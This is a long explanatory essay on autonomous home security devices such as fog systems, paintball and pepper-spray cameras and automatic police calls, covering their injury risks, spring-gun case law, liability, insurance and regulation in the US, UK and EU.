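A burglary fog system heats a mixture of glycol and water to fill a room with dense white fog, usually in well under a minute, so the burglar can't see what to steal. It doesn't need to aim at anyone. Shops have used these systems for decades. Some go off automatically when an alarm sensor trips, but Verisure, a European alarm company, sells a home version that its agents trigger remotely after confirming a break-in.

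The fog does much less harm to the wrong person than a projectile would. The neighbour who came to water the plants would be frightened and have to find the door. But she could also fall on the stairs or have an asthma attack, and officers who arrived soon afterwards wouldn't be able to see who was in the room.

Whether fog should start without a person's approval depends on how strong the evidence of a burglary is. On a first alert in the empty house, only 1.9 percent of the people were burglars, so automatic fog would make sense only if a useful discharge did more than fifty times as much good as a needless one did harm. A report of a broken window raised the chance of burglary to 85 percent. Fog would then be worthwhile even if a needless discharge did five times as much harm as a useful one did good, which is a much easier condition to meet, at least in a locked house with nobody home.

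### What "non-lethal" weapons do to people

Two 2017 systematic reviews by Haar and colleagues give the best overall picture of injuries from less-lethal weapons. *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* covers medical studies of projectiles such as rubber and plastic bullets, and *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* covers those of tear gas and pepper spray.

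| | Kinetic projectiles | Chemical irritants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the studies | 1,984 | 5,131 |
| Deaths | 53 (2.7%) | 2 (0.04%) |
| Permanent disabilities | 300 (15%) | 58 (1.1%) |

These percentages must overstate the chance that a person who is hit will die or lose an eye, because someone who goes home with a bruise rarely appears in a medical study. Nobody knows by how much, because police seldom record how many rounds they fire. The deaths also come from weapons whose projectiles are mostly heavier and harder than a paintball. A maker could fairly say that the 2.7 percent figure is almost useless for estimating Eve's risk.

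The pattern of injuries is more relevant. Hits to the head and neck caused about half of the deaths from projectiles and 83 percent of the permanent disabilities, so the danger depends heavily on where the round hits. Irritants did more harm in enclosed spaces and at higher doses, which is a concern in a covered porch or a hallway. A tear gas pellet poses both risks. In the irritant studies, the canisters and other projectiles carrying the chemical caused 231 impact injuries, 63 of them severe.

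Crowd control also differs from home security because other people at a protest can usually help someone who is hurt. If an automatic device blinds a man at an empty house at 3 a.m., there may be nobody there to call an ambulance.

Paintballs are dangerous mainly to the eyes, which is why players wear masks. *Ocular Trauma and Visual Outcome Secondary to Paintball Projectiles* (Alliman et al., 2009) describes 36 patients treated for paintball injuries at an eye hospital in Miami. The eyeball had ruptured in 28 percent of them, and 81 percent needed surgery. As with the other studies, the sample includes only people hurt badly enough to need treatment, but it shows how severely an ordinary paintball can injure someone without a mask, such as a visitor to a house.

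Aiming at the chest doesn't remove this risk. Paintball fields commonly limit guns to about 90 metres per second. A ball fired at that speed would take at least a third of a second to travel the 30 metres that OZ-IT advertises. A person who has just heard a countdown may duck in that time, which could bring his eyes down to where his chest was. The margin is smaller for a child, because a six-year-old's eyes are only about 25 centimetres above the middle of her chest, compared with about 40 in an adult.

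### A child, a deaf visitor, a paramedic and a thief

Rules on force differ between countries and between police and householders, but most share some basic requirements. There must be a real threat, the force must be necessary to stop it and proportionate to it, the person should get a warning where possible, and the force must end when the threat does. The UN Human Rights Office's *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020) applies these requirements to projectiles, advising police to fire them generally only at the lower abdomen or legs of a violent person, to address an imminent threat of injury. By that standard, the shot in Eve's promotional video is wrong in two ways, because the stranger had only failed to leave and the ball hit him in the chest.

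If an eight-year-old climbs the fence to fetch her ball, Eve's face recognition would correctly find no match for her, and the system would treat her as an intruder even though she is no threat to anyone. A maker could sensibly add a rule against firing at children, but the software would have to judge age from height and build, often in the dark, and a short adult burglar can look much like a tall 12-year-old. To be safe, the rule would have to spare anyone who might be a child, including some burglars.

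Even if the software is right about everything, there may be no good reason to fire. When a thief is already running away with a parcel, the threat has ended, and hitting him with a paintball won't recover the parcel. OZ-IT argues that the paint marks him for the police. But the camera has already filmed him, and if it has identified the wrong man, the paint would give officers a false reason to think he is the thief.

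Even if the thief were still on the porch, the force could be out of proportion to the theft. A parcel might be worth $50, and the householder can usually get a refund, so even a low risk that the thief loses an eye is hard to justify. Force is easier to justify against a man breaking down a bedroom door with people inside, but a rule based on an unknown face in a zone can't distinguish him from the parcel thief.

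In the paramedic's case, the injury may not be the worst result. She has come because the resident has collapsed and so can't switch off the gun or approve her visit. If she retreats during the countdown, as the maker intends, the resident loses minutes of treatment, which can easily be fatal in a cardiac arrest. Software that recognised uniforms would help, but a burglar could fool it by wearing a high-visibility jacket. Linking the camera to the emergency services would be safer, as long as the gun switched off whenever an ambulance was sent to the house, even if a neighbour had made the call.

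A deaf visitor can't hear a spoken countdown. Flashing lights and a large sign would reach some deaf visitors, but neither is much use to someone who is confused or can't read the language. Hearing visitors may not take the warning seriously, because Eve's reported wording doesn't mention a gun and people have begun to encounter other cameras that issue threats with no person involved. Someone who has learned to ignore an Alarm.com camera would have little reason to take Eve more seriously.

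Even a visitor who hears and believes the warning may be unable to obey it. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers seven metres in five seconds, and an old man with a stick covers perhaps four. If the gate is 12 metres away, neither can reach it in that time. A maker could base the warning time on how long a slow walker needs to reach the gate, about 15 seconds here, and add some time to understand the message. Better still, the device could be designed not to fire while the person is moving away.

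Getting a device to stop using force once someone has given up is harder than it sounds. First Backer's *Face Recognition & Paintball-Firing Home Security* promises that persistent intruders will feel "the wrath of a paintball attack". But a man hit in the eye may sink to the ground inside the action zone, and software that checks only whether he is still there would count him as persistent. An officer could see that he had given up. Developers could perhaps train a device to recognise raised hands or a fall, but if it used tear gas, the gas would keep affecting him after the device stopped firing.

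### How far the defenders' replies go

Defenders can rightly point out that a machine puts no guard at risk. An officer who sees a hand move towards a pocket may shoot because he fears for his life, while a drone can wait to see what comes out, since the worst that can happen to it is damage. Marston argues similarly that his drones can take greater risks than an officer.

The reply works for a drone that approaches an armed attacker so that a person doesn't have to, but it works badly for Eve, which gives people five seconds. Firing early is harder to justify when the device can wait. If the house is empty, only property is at stake, so much less force is justified. Dumanić's own example, an intruder in the house with a mother and child, is a far stronger case. But a resident who is awake could trigger the device herself, and if the family is asleep, a siren can wake them without the risk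 of shooting a teenager the camera failed to recognise.

A paintball also almost certainly kills less often than a bullet. If an automatic device took the place of a frightened, armed householder, it could prevent deaths, including those of some innocent people, but only where the householder would otherwise have fired. At nearly every visit, nobody would have fired without the device, and a device that is always on would shoot far more often than a householder does.

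The porch cameras in the earlier example raised about 98 million false alerts a year. If one in ten of the people they flagged stayed past a countdown, armed versions would fire on nearly 10 million innocent people a year. If only one in 10,000 of those people lost the sight in an eye, that would be about 980 people a year. Both rates are guesses. A maker who relies on the comparison with guns would need to measure them.

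The remaining defence of the device is that it always warns first, so anyone it shoots has chosen to stay. This argument has some merit for a healthy adult who hears the warning, understands it and has time to leave. That person has a chance to avoid injury, unlike someone who walks into a spring gun, a hidden trap that the law has long treated harshly.

But staying after a warning is poor evidence that someone is a burglar. Suppose nine out of ten burglars run when they hear the warning, and eight out of ten innocent visitors leave, while the rest stay because they are deaf, confused, too slow, or certain they have a right to be there. Burglars are then half as likely to stay as innocent people are. In the empty house, the chance that someone who stays is a burglar would fall from 1.9 percent before the warning to about 0.9 percent after it, far below the example's 98 percent threshold for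 force.

The more burglars the warning drives away, the larger the share of innocent people among those who stay. The few burglars who stay may well be the most dangerous, and someone could reasonably argue for using force against them. To identify them, the device would need evidence of what they were doing, such as attacking someone, because a deaf visitor might also fail to leave after the warning.

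## Who is liable when the wrong person is hurt?

No court appears to have ruled yet on who must pay when an armed camera injures the wrong person, such as a courier. The closest precedents are two centuries of cases about guns that householders rigged to fire at whoever opened a door or touched a wire. Liability for a wrongful police call is harder to work out, because several people contribute to the harm and each can blame another.

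### A tulip garden, a farmhouse and a garage

In the 1820s an Englishman named Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves took more than £20 worth of flowers and roots, he set up a spring gun, which fires when someone disturbs a wire, and posted no notice. A 19-year-old named Bird went in to fetch a stray peafowl and set off the gun, which severely wounded him above the knee, according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a summary for law students.

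Bird won his case, *Bird v Holbrook* (1828). English judges at the time cared mainly about whether a trespasser had notice of the danger, and in 1820 they had refused to compensate one who knew that a wood contained spring guns. Justice Burrough gave a broader reason for finding in Bird's favour. If Holbrook had been there, he could not lawfully have even detained Bird, and "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". American courts adopted the same rule, including Connecticut's in *State v. Moore* (1863).

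Bird was innocent, but the rule can also protect a thief. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that people had broken into for years. As Petersen describes in *Katko v. Briney*, Edward Briney rigged a shotgun to fire when a bedroom door opened. He first aimed it at stomach height, then, at his wife's suggestion, lowered it to hit an intruder's legs. The shot hit Marvin Katko in the ankle. Katko was fined $50 for petty larceny, Time reported, and then sued the Brineys.

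A jury awarded Katko $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in 1971, reasoning that human life far outweighs an interest in property, according to Legal Dictionary's *Katko v. Briney*. Chief Justice Moore noted that the case did not concern a man's right to protect his home and family, since the Brineys lived several miles away.

A California case three years later did involve a home. Don Ceballos lived above his garage in San Anselmo and sometimes slept in the garage. After a theft and an attempted break-in, he wired a loaded pistol to the garage doors. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys aged 15 and 16 came to the house. The older boy pried off the lock with a crowbar and opened the door, and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon.

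Ceballos argued that because he could lawfully have shot Stephen himself to stop a burglary, he could use a trap gun to do it. In *People v. Ceballos*, Burke (1974) rejected this argument for a unanimous California Supreme Court. The court held that deadly force was justified only against a crime that threatened death or serious injury, and this burglary threatened nobody because only the boys were there. Burke added that a person on the spot may realise he has no need to shoot, whereas "deadly mechanical devices are without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firefighters and police.

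Some states don't hold the owner of a trap liable if the intruder turns out to be someone he could lawfully have shot himself. Burke refused to adopt that exception in criminal cases, because the owner's guilt would then depend on whether the trap happened to shoot a murderer or a child.

Even where the exception exists, it protects the owner less than if he had used force in person. Someone who shoots because of a reasonable mistake may have a defence. But under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law that Burke quotes, the owner of a deadly trap is protected only if the intruder really was dangerous. A Georgia court affirmed the conviction of a man who set a trap gun in a trailer, where it killed an acquaintance, according to Casebriefs' *Bishop v State*.

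### Devices that hurt without maiming

These cases leave room for milder devices. The Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, allows a device to protect property under section 3.06(5) if it meets three conditions:

- The owner has not designed it to cause death or serious injury, and does not know it to create a substantial risk of either.
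- Using it is reasonable in the circumstances as the owner believes them to be.
- People customarily use such devices for that purpose, or the owner takes reasonable care to let probable intruders know about it.

The code is not law, but Tennessee Statutes' *Use of device to protect property* copies these conditions almost word for word. Texas dropped the last one. Under its version, reproduced in Texas Penal Code's *§ 9.41. Protection of One's Own Property* (2013), the device must be reasonable given the circumstances as the owner saw them "when he installs the device". That suits a barbed-wire fence, which stays much the same for years. But a camera's maker can change whom it fires at with an overnight update, and a Texas owner could argue that he can be judged only on what he knew when he installed it.

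*The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926), which Burke cites repeatedly, explains why courts tolerate barbed wire even though it can hurt a harmless trespasser as easily as a thief. The wire does little damage, and it mostly works by keeping people out, because they can see it or at least expect it. It also rarely hurts lawful visitors, because they come in by the path or the gate.

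### A burglar and a courier

Suppose a householder in Tennessee mounts a camera that sprays pepper gel after a spoken warning, and puts up a large sign about it. At 2 a.m. a burglar forces the back door of the empty house and ignores the warning, and the camera sprays him in the face. He recovers within hours.

The householder probably has a defence to a criminal charge. Irritants do much less lasting harm than projectiles, so a spray could well meet the first condition. A pellet that carries the irritant may not, because it can destroy an eye, and the code treats the lasting loss of an organ's function as serious injury. A householder who had read about such injuries would struggle to deny knowing the risk. Irritant cameras aren't customary, so he needs the sign.

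The next evening a courier walks up to the front door with a parcel. The software mistakes his scanner for a crowbar, and the camera sprays him.

The courier had ordinary permission to walk to the door, so there was no trespass to prevent. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is entitled to use force can still be guilty of recklessly or negligently injuring an innocent person. If the householder left the camera armed after learning that it had threatened two couriers that month, a prosecutor could call that reckless. The code does not limit civil claims, so the courier could sue even if nobody prosecuted.

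Bohlen and Burns found no case in which a dangerous barrier blocked a normal entrance, but they thought the owner should be liable unless he made sure lawful visitors knew about the barrier. A camera over a front door guards this kind of entrance.

The householder's best argument is that the camera told the courier to leave. An owner can withdraw a visitor's permission to be on the property, but the visitor becomes a trespasser only if they stay beyond a reasonable time to leave. PaintCam Eve's five-second countdown would often be too short. A courier who was still walking away when the camera fired would have a strong claim.

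### Whether software supplies the missing judgement

Recognition software only partly overcomes the old objection to traps, though a maker could argue that the objection no longer applies because the camera judges whom it is about to hit. Bohlen and Burns listed three things that a device can't do: tell a lawful visitor from an intruder, choose the right amount of force, and give a warning at the time. An AI camera can give a warning. It can choose between a siren and a spray, but it can't take someone by the arm as a guard could. Bohlen and Burns conceded that a watchdog recognises the most frequent visitors, and a camera with a list of saved faces does little more than that.

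Better software would help in the courier's case, but it wouldn't have helped Ceballos, because his gun hit Stephen, who was a real burglar. Ceballos lost because nobody's life was in danger. The same reasoning would apply to a camera that guards an empty house with deadly force, however accurate it is.

The Restatement's rule on deadly traps also puts the risk of error on the owner. If software is right 99 times in 100 about who is dangerous, the owner still has no privilege to hurt the hundredth person, even if relying on it was reasonable. Good test results are more useful for a mild device, because the Model Penal Code requires that using it be reasonable.

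Advocates have a better argument when someone is at home. *§ 20.04 Spring Guns*, part of a criminal law treatise, sets out their view that a resident who may lawfully use deadly force should be free to use a mechanical "agent" instead, which could especially help someone old or infirm. If a camera could reliably recognise an armed attacker outside an occupied bedroom, much of Burke's reasoning about devices that can't judge would no longer apply. But a maker would be asking a court to accept that reliability based on its tests, and a California court would also have to depart from Burke's refusal to excuse deadly traps that happen to hit the right person. Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, treats the Iowa case as a starting point for security robots.

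### Who pays for a wrongful police call

Now suppose the camera has no weapon but calls the police by itself. It reports the neighbour with the misdelivered parcel as a burglar, and an officer breaks the neighbour's wrist while handcuffing him.

The householder was asleep, so is unlikely to have committed a crime. Laws against false reports generally require that the person knew the report was false. California's, for example, applies this test both to someone who reports an emergency and to someone who causes one to be reported. The man whose hoax call led police to kill Andrew Finch in Wichita received a 20-year sentence, but he had invented the shooting he reported.

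Under the Model Penal Code's definition, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes it isn't. In the empty-house example, about 98 percent of first alerts were false. Someone who knew that figure and still let every alert go to the police as a "burglary in progress" would come close to knowing, under this definition, that the reports were false. Prosecutors have not treated owners of ordinary burglar alarms this way, but an ordinary alarm reports only that a sensor has tripped, which is usually true, while a camera's message can contain a false accusation.

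Fines for false alarms usually don't require proof that anyone knew the alarm was false. Many American cities allow a few free false alarms a year and then charge for each one. Sandy Springs, Georgia, fines the alarm company instead of the customer, and a federal appeals court rejected the industry's challenge in 2020. Fining the company gives it a reason to filter out more false alarms, but the money goes to the city, so the neighbour still has to sue someone for compensation for his injured wrist.

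The injured person's most likely claim is negligence. He must show that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby injured him. To decide whether care was reasonable, judges have sometimes compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it was expected to prevent, an approach Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Here the precaution is to have a human agent look at the clip before the system acts.

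Ring charges $0.99 for an extra reviewed event. Suppose this check stops 90 percent of false calls, and one false call in 100,000 leads to an injury worth $2 million. In the empty house, each check would prevent about $18 of expected harm. The 30-second delay would let about one burglar in 25 get away before the police arrived. At $5,000 a burglar, that adds about $4 per alert, bringing the cost of a check to about $5. Skipping a $5 precaution that prevents $18 of harm looks negligent. But if only one false call in a million led to an injury, the check would prevent about $2 of harm, not counting fright and wasted police time, so a court would need to know the injury rate, which nobody has published.

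California also makes it harder to sue people over what they tell the police. Since 2021, people have lost this protection for a false report only if they knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The protection exists so that frightened people will call for help, and it's unclear whether a court would extend it to a company whose software makes thousands of calls that no person has reviewed.

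If a monitoring company was involved, its contract with the householder probably limits its liability, often to a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Courts usually enforce these limits for ordinary carelessness but often not for gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that such clauses did not protect an alarm company from a claim of gross negligence after a dispatcher failed to pass on fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper.

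The neighbour never signed the contract, so the limit shouldn't bind him. But many alarm contracts also require the customer to reimburse the company for claims by other people. If the neighbour wins $50,000 from the company, the company could demand that money from the customer.

A bystander can usually bring a product liability claim against the maker if the product was defective. In many states he would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury, and he could point to a version of the camera that waits for an agent's approval. American courts have disagreed about whether software alone is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app. A doorbell camera is a physical object with software inside, so its maker would find it harder to argue that it doesn't sell a product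 than would a company that sells detection software for cameras customers already own.

The police would defend their use of force by citing the report they received. American courts judge an officer's force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, and officers are often immune from damages unless they broke clearly established law. A detailed, confidently worded false report makes the officers' conduct look more reasonable, but it also strengthens the case against whoever produced it.

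A maker has a reason besides safety to keep a person in the process, because a human agent who approves a mistaken call to the police shares the blame for it. If the camera calls the police directly, the only decisions that lead officers to the neighbour are the maker's design and the householder's choice to switch the feature on.

### The claims in the Kenwood lawsuit

The four students whom police held at gunpoint at Kenwood High School over a bag of Doritos are suing. They filed on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board, the principal, the district's safety director and police officers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

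The claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment, negligence and gross negligence. The students' lawyer, Lon Engle, also named product liability in a report carried by WSVN. The students want compensatory and punitive damages, and an order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

Each claim fits some defendants better than others. Constitutional limits on searches normally bind governments and people acting for them, so the students may struggle to apply those limits to a private software company. The false arrest claim fits the officers. Gross negligence requires much more than a simple mistake, and the students may cite the principal's texts as evidence of her attitude. When the resource officer told her afterwards that it had been a bag of chips, she allegedly replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking".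 But her texts are weak evidence of how careful she was during the incident, because she sent them after it was over.

Omnilert told CBS News that its involvement ended when the safety team resolved the alert, and that "the system operated as designed". The first point could help the company considerably, because a defendant can escape liability if someone else's later, unforeseeable act was the real cause of the harm. Here, the principal revived an alert that three officials had cancelled. The students can answer that it is foreseeable for a busy principal to overlook a text message.

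The second point is weaker, because a plaintiff who brings a design claim accepts that the system worked as intended and argues that the intended behavior was unsafe. The district may also have chosen part of the design. According to the complaint, it had configured the system to notify administrators and police once an Omnilert reviewer approved an alert. If a householder changes a camera's settings from "notify me" to "call the police," the maker could similarly argue that the householder chose that part of the design.

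A verdict on the negligence and product claims would be the most useful for cases involving home cameras, because the claims against the school and county depend on public duties that a householder doesn't have.

### Europe's new rules for defective software

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), software is a product, whether it comes inside a device or runs on the maker's servers. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product.

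An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product may change as it continues to learn.

One false alert doesn't prove a defect, since nobody can expect a camera never to make a mistake. Proving a defect could be very difficult for a courier in Munich who knows nothing about the model that flagged him. If he presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the maker can try to rebut this. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the claim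 is likely to be right but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Several of the American defences would be much weaker in Europe. Under the directive, the maker can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. Its liability also doesn't shrink because a third party contributed to the damage. On facts like Kenwood's, if the alert was defective and still counted as a cause, the principal's mistake wouldn't by itself reduce what the maker owed. The maker also can't avoid liability by showing that the camera was safe when it left the factory if its own later update caused the defect. A major update, such as one that added automatic police calls in 2027, could bring an older camera under the new rules.

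The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, and damage to private property or data. The neighbour's broken wrist qualifies, and a diagnosed anxiety disorder after an arrest at gunpoint might too. Humiliation and an hour in handcuffs probably don't qualify. The householder isn't liable under the directive just for using the camera, so a claim against him would depend on national law.

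### What home insurance would pay

An injured visitor may find it easiest to sue the householder, whose address he knows and who probably has insurance. A standard American homeowner's policy, the HO-3, covers liability for accidental injury to other people but excludes injury that the policyholder expected or intended.

That exclusion usually applies even if the injury is worse than the policyholder intended, or if a different person suffers it. If the owner of an armed camera set it to spray burglars and it sprayed a courier, the insurer could argue that he intended to hurt somebody and that the policy doesn't cover the mistake. The owner could reply that he meant only to frighten people away, but this is less convincing if he chose the automatic firing mode.

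The form makes an exception for bodily injury from reasonable force that an insured person uses to protect people or property. Under that exception, the policy might pay for an injured burglar but perhaps not for an injured courier. The insurer could also argue that no insured person used force if the camera fired while its owner was asleep.

Insurance is more likely to cover a wrongful police call, because a householder who switches on automatic calls doesn't normally expect or intend anyone to be hurt. But if the police only frighten and embarrass the neighbour, the policy may not pay, since its basic cover is for bodily injury. Some insurers sell extra cover for "personal injury", which typically includes false arrest, but a householder would need to check whether it covers an arrest by officers his camera called.

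## What do regulators require or forbid?

Regulators can forbid a device or set conditions on it before it hurts anyone, while an injured person, such as a courier, can sue only afterward. No legislature appears to have written a law for home cameras that respond on their own. The rules that apply come from privacy, advertising, telephone, aviation and weapons law, and most were written for other purposes.

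### Recognising a face

If a camera tries to identify a visitor, privacy law can restrict it even before it responds. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 forbids private entities from collecting a scan of someone's face geometry unless they first tell the person in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. A doorbell camera can't get that release from a courier before it scans his face. He could claim $1,000 for a negligent violation, or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person count as one violation, but negligently scanning 500 different strangers at a house in a year could still cost $500,000.

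That probably explains why Ring doesn't offer Familiar Faces in Illinois. Ring also withholds the feature in Texas and in Portland, Oregon. Illinois and Texas have the two strongest state biometric laws, according to Biometric Update. Portland's ban covers private entities in places of public accommodation, such as shops, according to Reader's Digest. A porch may well fall outside that ban, so Ring seems to be withholding the feature there as a precaution.

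Ring's planned launch of Unusual Event Alerts and Active Warnings excluded Illinois but not Texas or Portland, according to SecurityInfoWatch, which gave no reason. One possible reason is that people in Illinois can sue over a scan of their own face, while only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law on face scans. The Illinois law doesn't restrict detecting a person, which is all Active Warnings need to do, according to Ring. If the law is the reason for the exclusion, a rule about face scans has kept an automatic spoken warning out of the state.

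Elsewhere, Ring says its users are responsible for following any state law that requires consent, according to Android Authority. That is difficult for a householder, because a camera has to scan every face in view to recognize familiar ones.

In the European Union, a householder's duties depend on where the camera points. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts a "purely personal or household activity". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2014 that filming even part of a public space takes a camera outside the household exemption. The court was applying the GDPR's predecessor, but the GDPR kept the exemption in nearly the same words. The case concerned František Ryneš, a Czech man who put up a camera at his house after vandals had broken his windows several times. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. When someone broke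 another window in 2007, the recording led the police to two suspects, and one of them challenged its legality.

The court accepted that protecting a family and its property can be a legitimate reason to film, so the judgment didn't make such cameras illegal. A householder whose camera covers the pavement must tell people about it and delete footage she no longer needs. Recognising faces is much harder to justify, because the GDPR generally requires explicit consent before anyone uses biometric data to identify a person. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example of a hotel that scans its guests to spot VIPs. The hotel needs consent from every guest it scans, not only the VIPs. A doorbell that scans strangers to find the residents needs the strangers' consent too.

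Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to regulating autonomous response. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A spoken warning probably doesn't qualify, but an automatic police call might, because it can lead to an arrest. There are exceptions for decisions that are needed for a contract, authorised by a specific law or based on explicit consent, but a neighbour who comes to the door with a misdelivered parcel has no contract and hasn't consented. No court appears to have applied Article 22 to a home camera. If the camera films only the householder's garden, the householder is exempt from the GDPR, although the companies that process the footage may still have to comply.

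### What companies may claim

American makers don't need a federal regulator to approve a camera's accuracy before they sell it. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose practices are unfair or deceptive, and two of its cases concern automated security.

The first was against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to compare shoppers in hundreds of stores with tens of thousands of pictures of suspects. Many of the pictures were poor images from security cameras and employees' phones. The FTC says the system produced thousands of false matches, some with people first recorded thousands of miles away. Staff alerted to these matches followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. False matches were more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

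Rite Aid settled in December 2023. The order banned it for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If Rite Aid later used another biometric security system, it would have to put safeguards in place, notify the people the system flagged, and answer their complaints in writing. It would also have to stop using the system if it couldn't control the risks. The ban would run until about 2029, but it now has little practical effect because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025.

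The FTC also alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid didn't test the software before using it or track false matches afterwards. A home monitoring company that sent police to people without keeping records of false matches could face a similar complaint. The FTC would have to show that the practice caused substantial injury to consumers, and the company might argue that a passer-by who never bought anything isn't a consumer.

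The second case, in November 2024, was about advertising. Evolv, whose scanners the Nashville school district would add after the Antioch shooting, had sold its system to more than 800 schools in 40 states. The FTC said the company falsely claimed that its AI would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50 percent.

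The FTC's announcement doesn't define that percentage. If it means that half of all harmless students set off the scanner, a school of 1,000 would have to check about 500 of them every morning. If it means that half of the alarms were false, the other half were for real weapons, which is hard to believe in a school.

The FTC's settlement with Evolv bars the company from misrepresenting its detection, false alarm rates, test results or use of AI. It also lets some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. All five commissioners voted for the action, although one of them, Holyoak (2024), objected to the cancellation right. The FTC filed the order in federal court for a judge to sign, and the terms it announced include no fine. Evolv can still sell scanners to schools.

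In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, whose face recognition software runs in home security systems, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software had no racial or gender bias. The resulting order requires the company to back such claims with competent testing. A camera maker that advertises "95% fewer false alarms" can therefore expect to need evidence. But the FTC has much less basis for acting against a maker that promises nothing about accuracy, even if its camera is often wrong.

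### Calling the police

Long before AI cameras, householders could buy diallers that phoned the police and played a recorded message when a sensor tripped. Many American cities banned these devices because false calls tied up emergency lines, and the alarm industry's own model ordinance also prohibits them.

At the federal level, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids calls to 911 and police emergency lines that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, except for emergency purposes or with the consent of the agency called. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A camera's call about a real break-in would probably fall under the emergency exception. It's less clear whether the exception covers a call made because the camera mistook a neighbour for a burglar.

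Pennsylvania makes it an offence to let an alarm or automatic dialler cause more than three false alarms in 12 months. Florida requires monitoring staff to phone the property before asking the police to respond to a burglar alarm, and to try to verify the alarm another way if nobody answers. Staff may skip the calls if they can check the alarm through working video or audio. This exception assumes that a person is watching or listening, so a company that replaced its staff with a vision-language model would have trouble relying on it.

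Many cities require an alarm permit, and can fine the holder or suspend police response after repeated false alarms. Whether a camera needs a permit depends on how the ordinance defines an alarm. A camera that only notifies the householder usually won't need one. Switching on automatic police calls could bring it under that definition without the householder realising.

Many of the old rules on diallers may not cover new cameras, because they describe a device that plays a message over a telephone line, and a new camera could send data straight to the dispatcher's screen. For now, an emergency centre has to agree to accept that data, so a city can refuse automatic camera alerts without passing a law, as verified response cities already do with unchecked alarms.

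### Using force

In the United States, section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 bans operating a drone equipped with a dangerous weapon without authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration, but federal law has no such ban on armed cameras. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000. A dangerous weapon is one readily capable of causing death or serious bodily injury. A paintball gun might qualify because it can injure eyes, while pepper gel is more doubtful. The agency generally doesn't regulate flights inside buildings, so it's unclear how far the ban applies to a drone that never goes outdoors.

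Oregon makes it a crime to operate a drone that can fire a bullet or other projectile, which seems to include a paintball. In 2023 Massachusetts legislators introduced a bill to ban the manufacture, sale and use of robots with weapons mounted on them, with exceptions that included military work. The bill covered irritants and impact projectiles as well as guns, but it defined a robot by its ability to move around, so it probably would not have applied to a gun on a porch wall. Boston Dynamics, which makes four-legged robots, supported the bill, but it did not pass in that session.

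The oldest laws are the most likely to cover a fixed device. Minnesota, for example, makes it a crime to set a spring gun "or other like dangerous weapon or device", even if nobody gets hurt. A prosecutor could argue that a camera with a projectile gun is a modern spring gun. The maker would reply that it gives a warning and that its projectiles aren't deadly.

Britain is much stricter about irritants. Section 5 of the Firearms Act 1968 prohibits possessing, without official authority, any weapon designed or adapted to discharge "any noxious liquid, gas or other thing". The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. A householder in London who bought a camera loaded with tear gas could therefore commit an offence just by possessing it. Security fog can be legal because it isn't normally noxious and its makers don't design it as a weapon.

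Britain's Offences against the Person Act 1861 makes it a crime to set a spring gun or similar device intending to kill or seriously injure a trespasser, except inside a house between sunset and sunrise. Parliament presumably made the exception to protect families while they slept. It doesn't permit anyone to possess a prohibited weapon, and a householder whose trap hurt somebody could still face other charges.

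### How the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and design for human oversight. A system can be classified as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the list with examples. The table applies these examples to home security.

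| System | Probable class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that warns anyone in a zone | Not high-risk | It detects people without identifying them |
| Camera that follows a man by his dark jacket | Not high-risk | Clothing is not biometric data |
| Face scanner that lets registered residents in | Not high-risk | Residents agree to register and present themselves |
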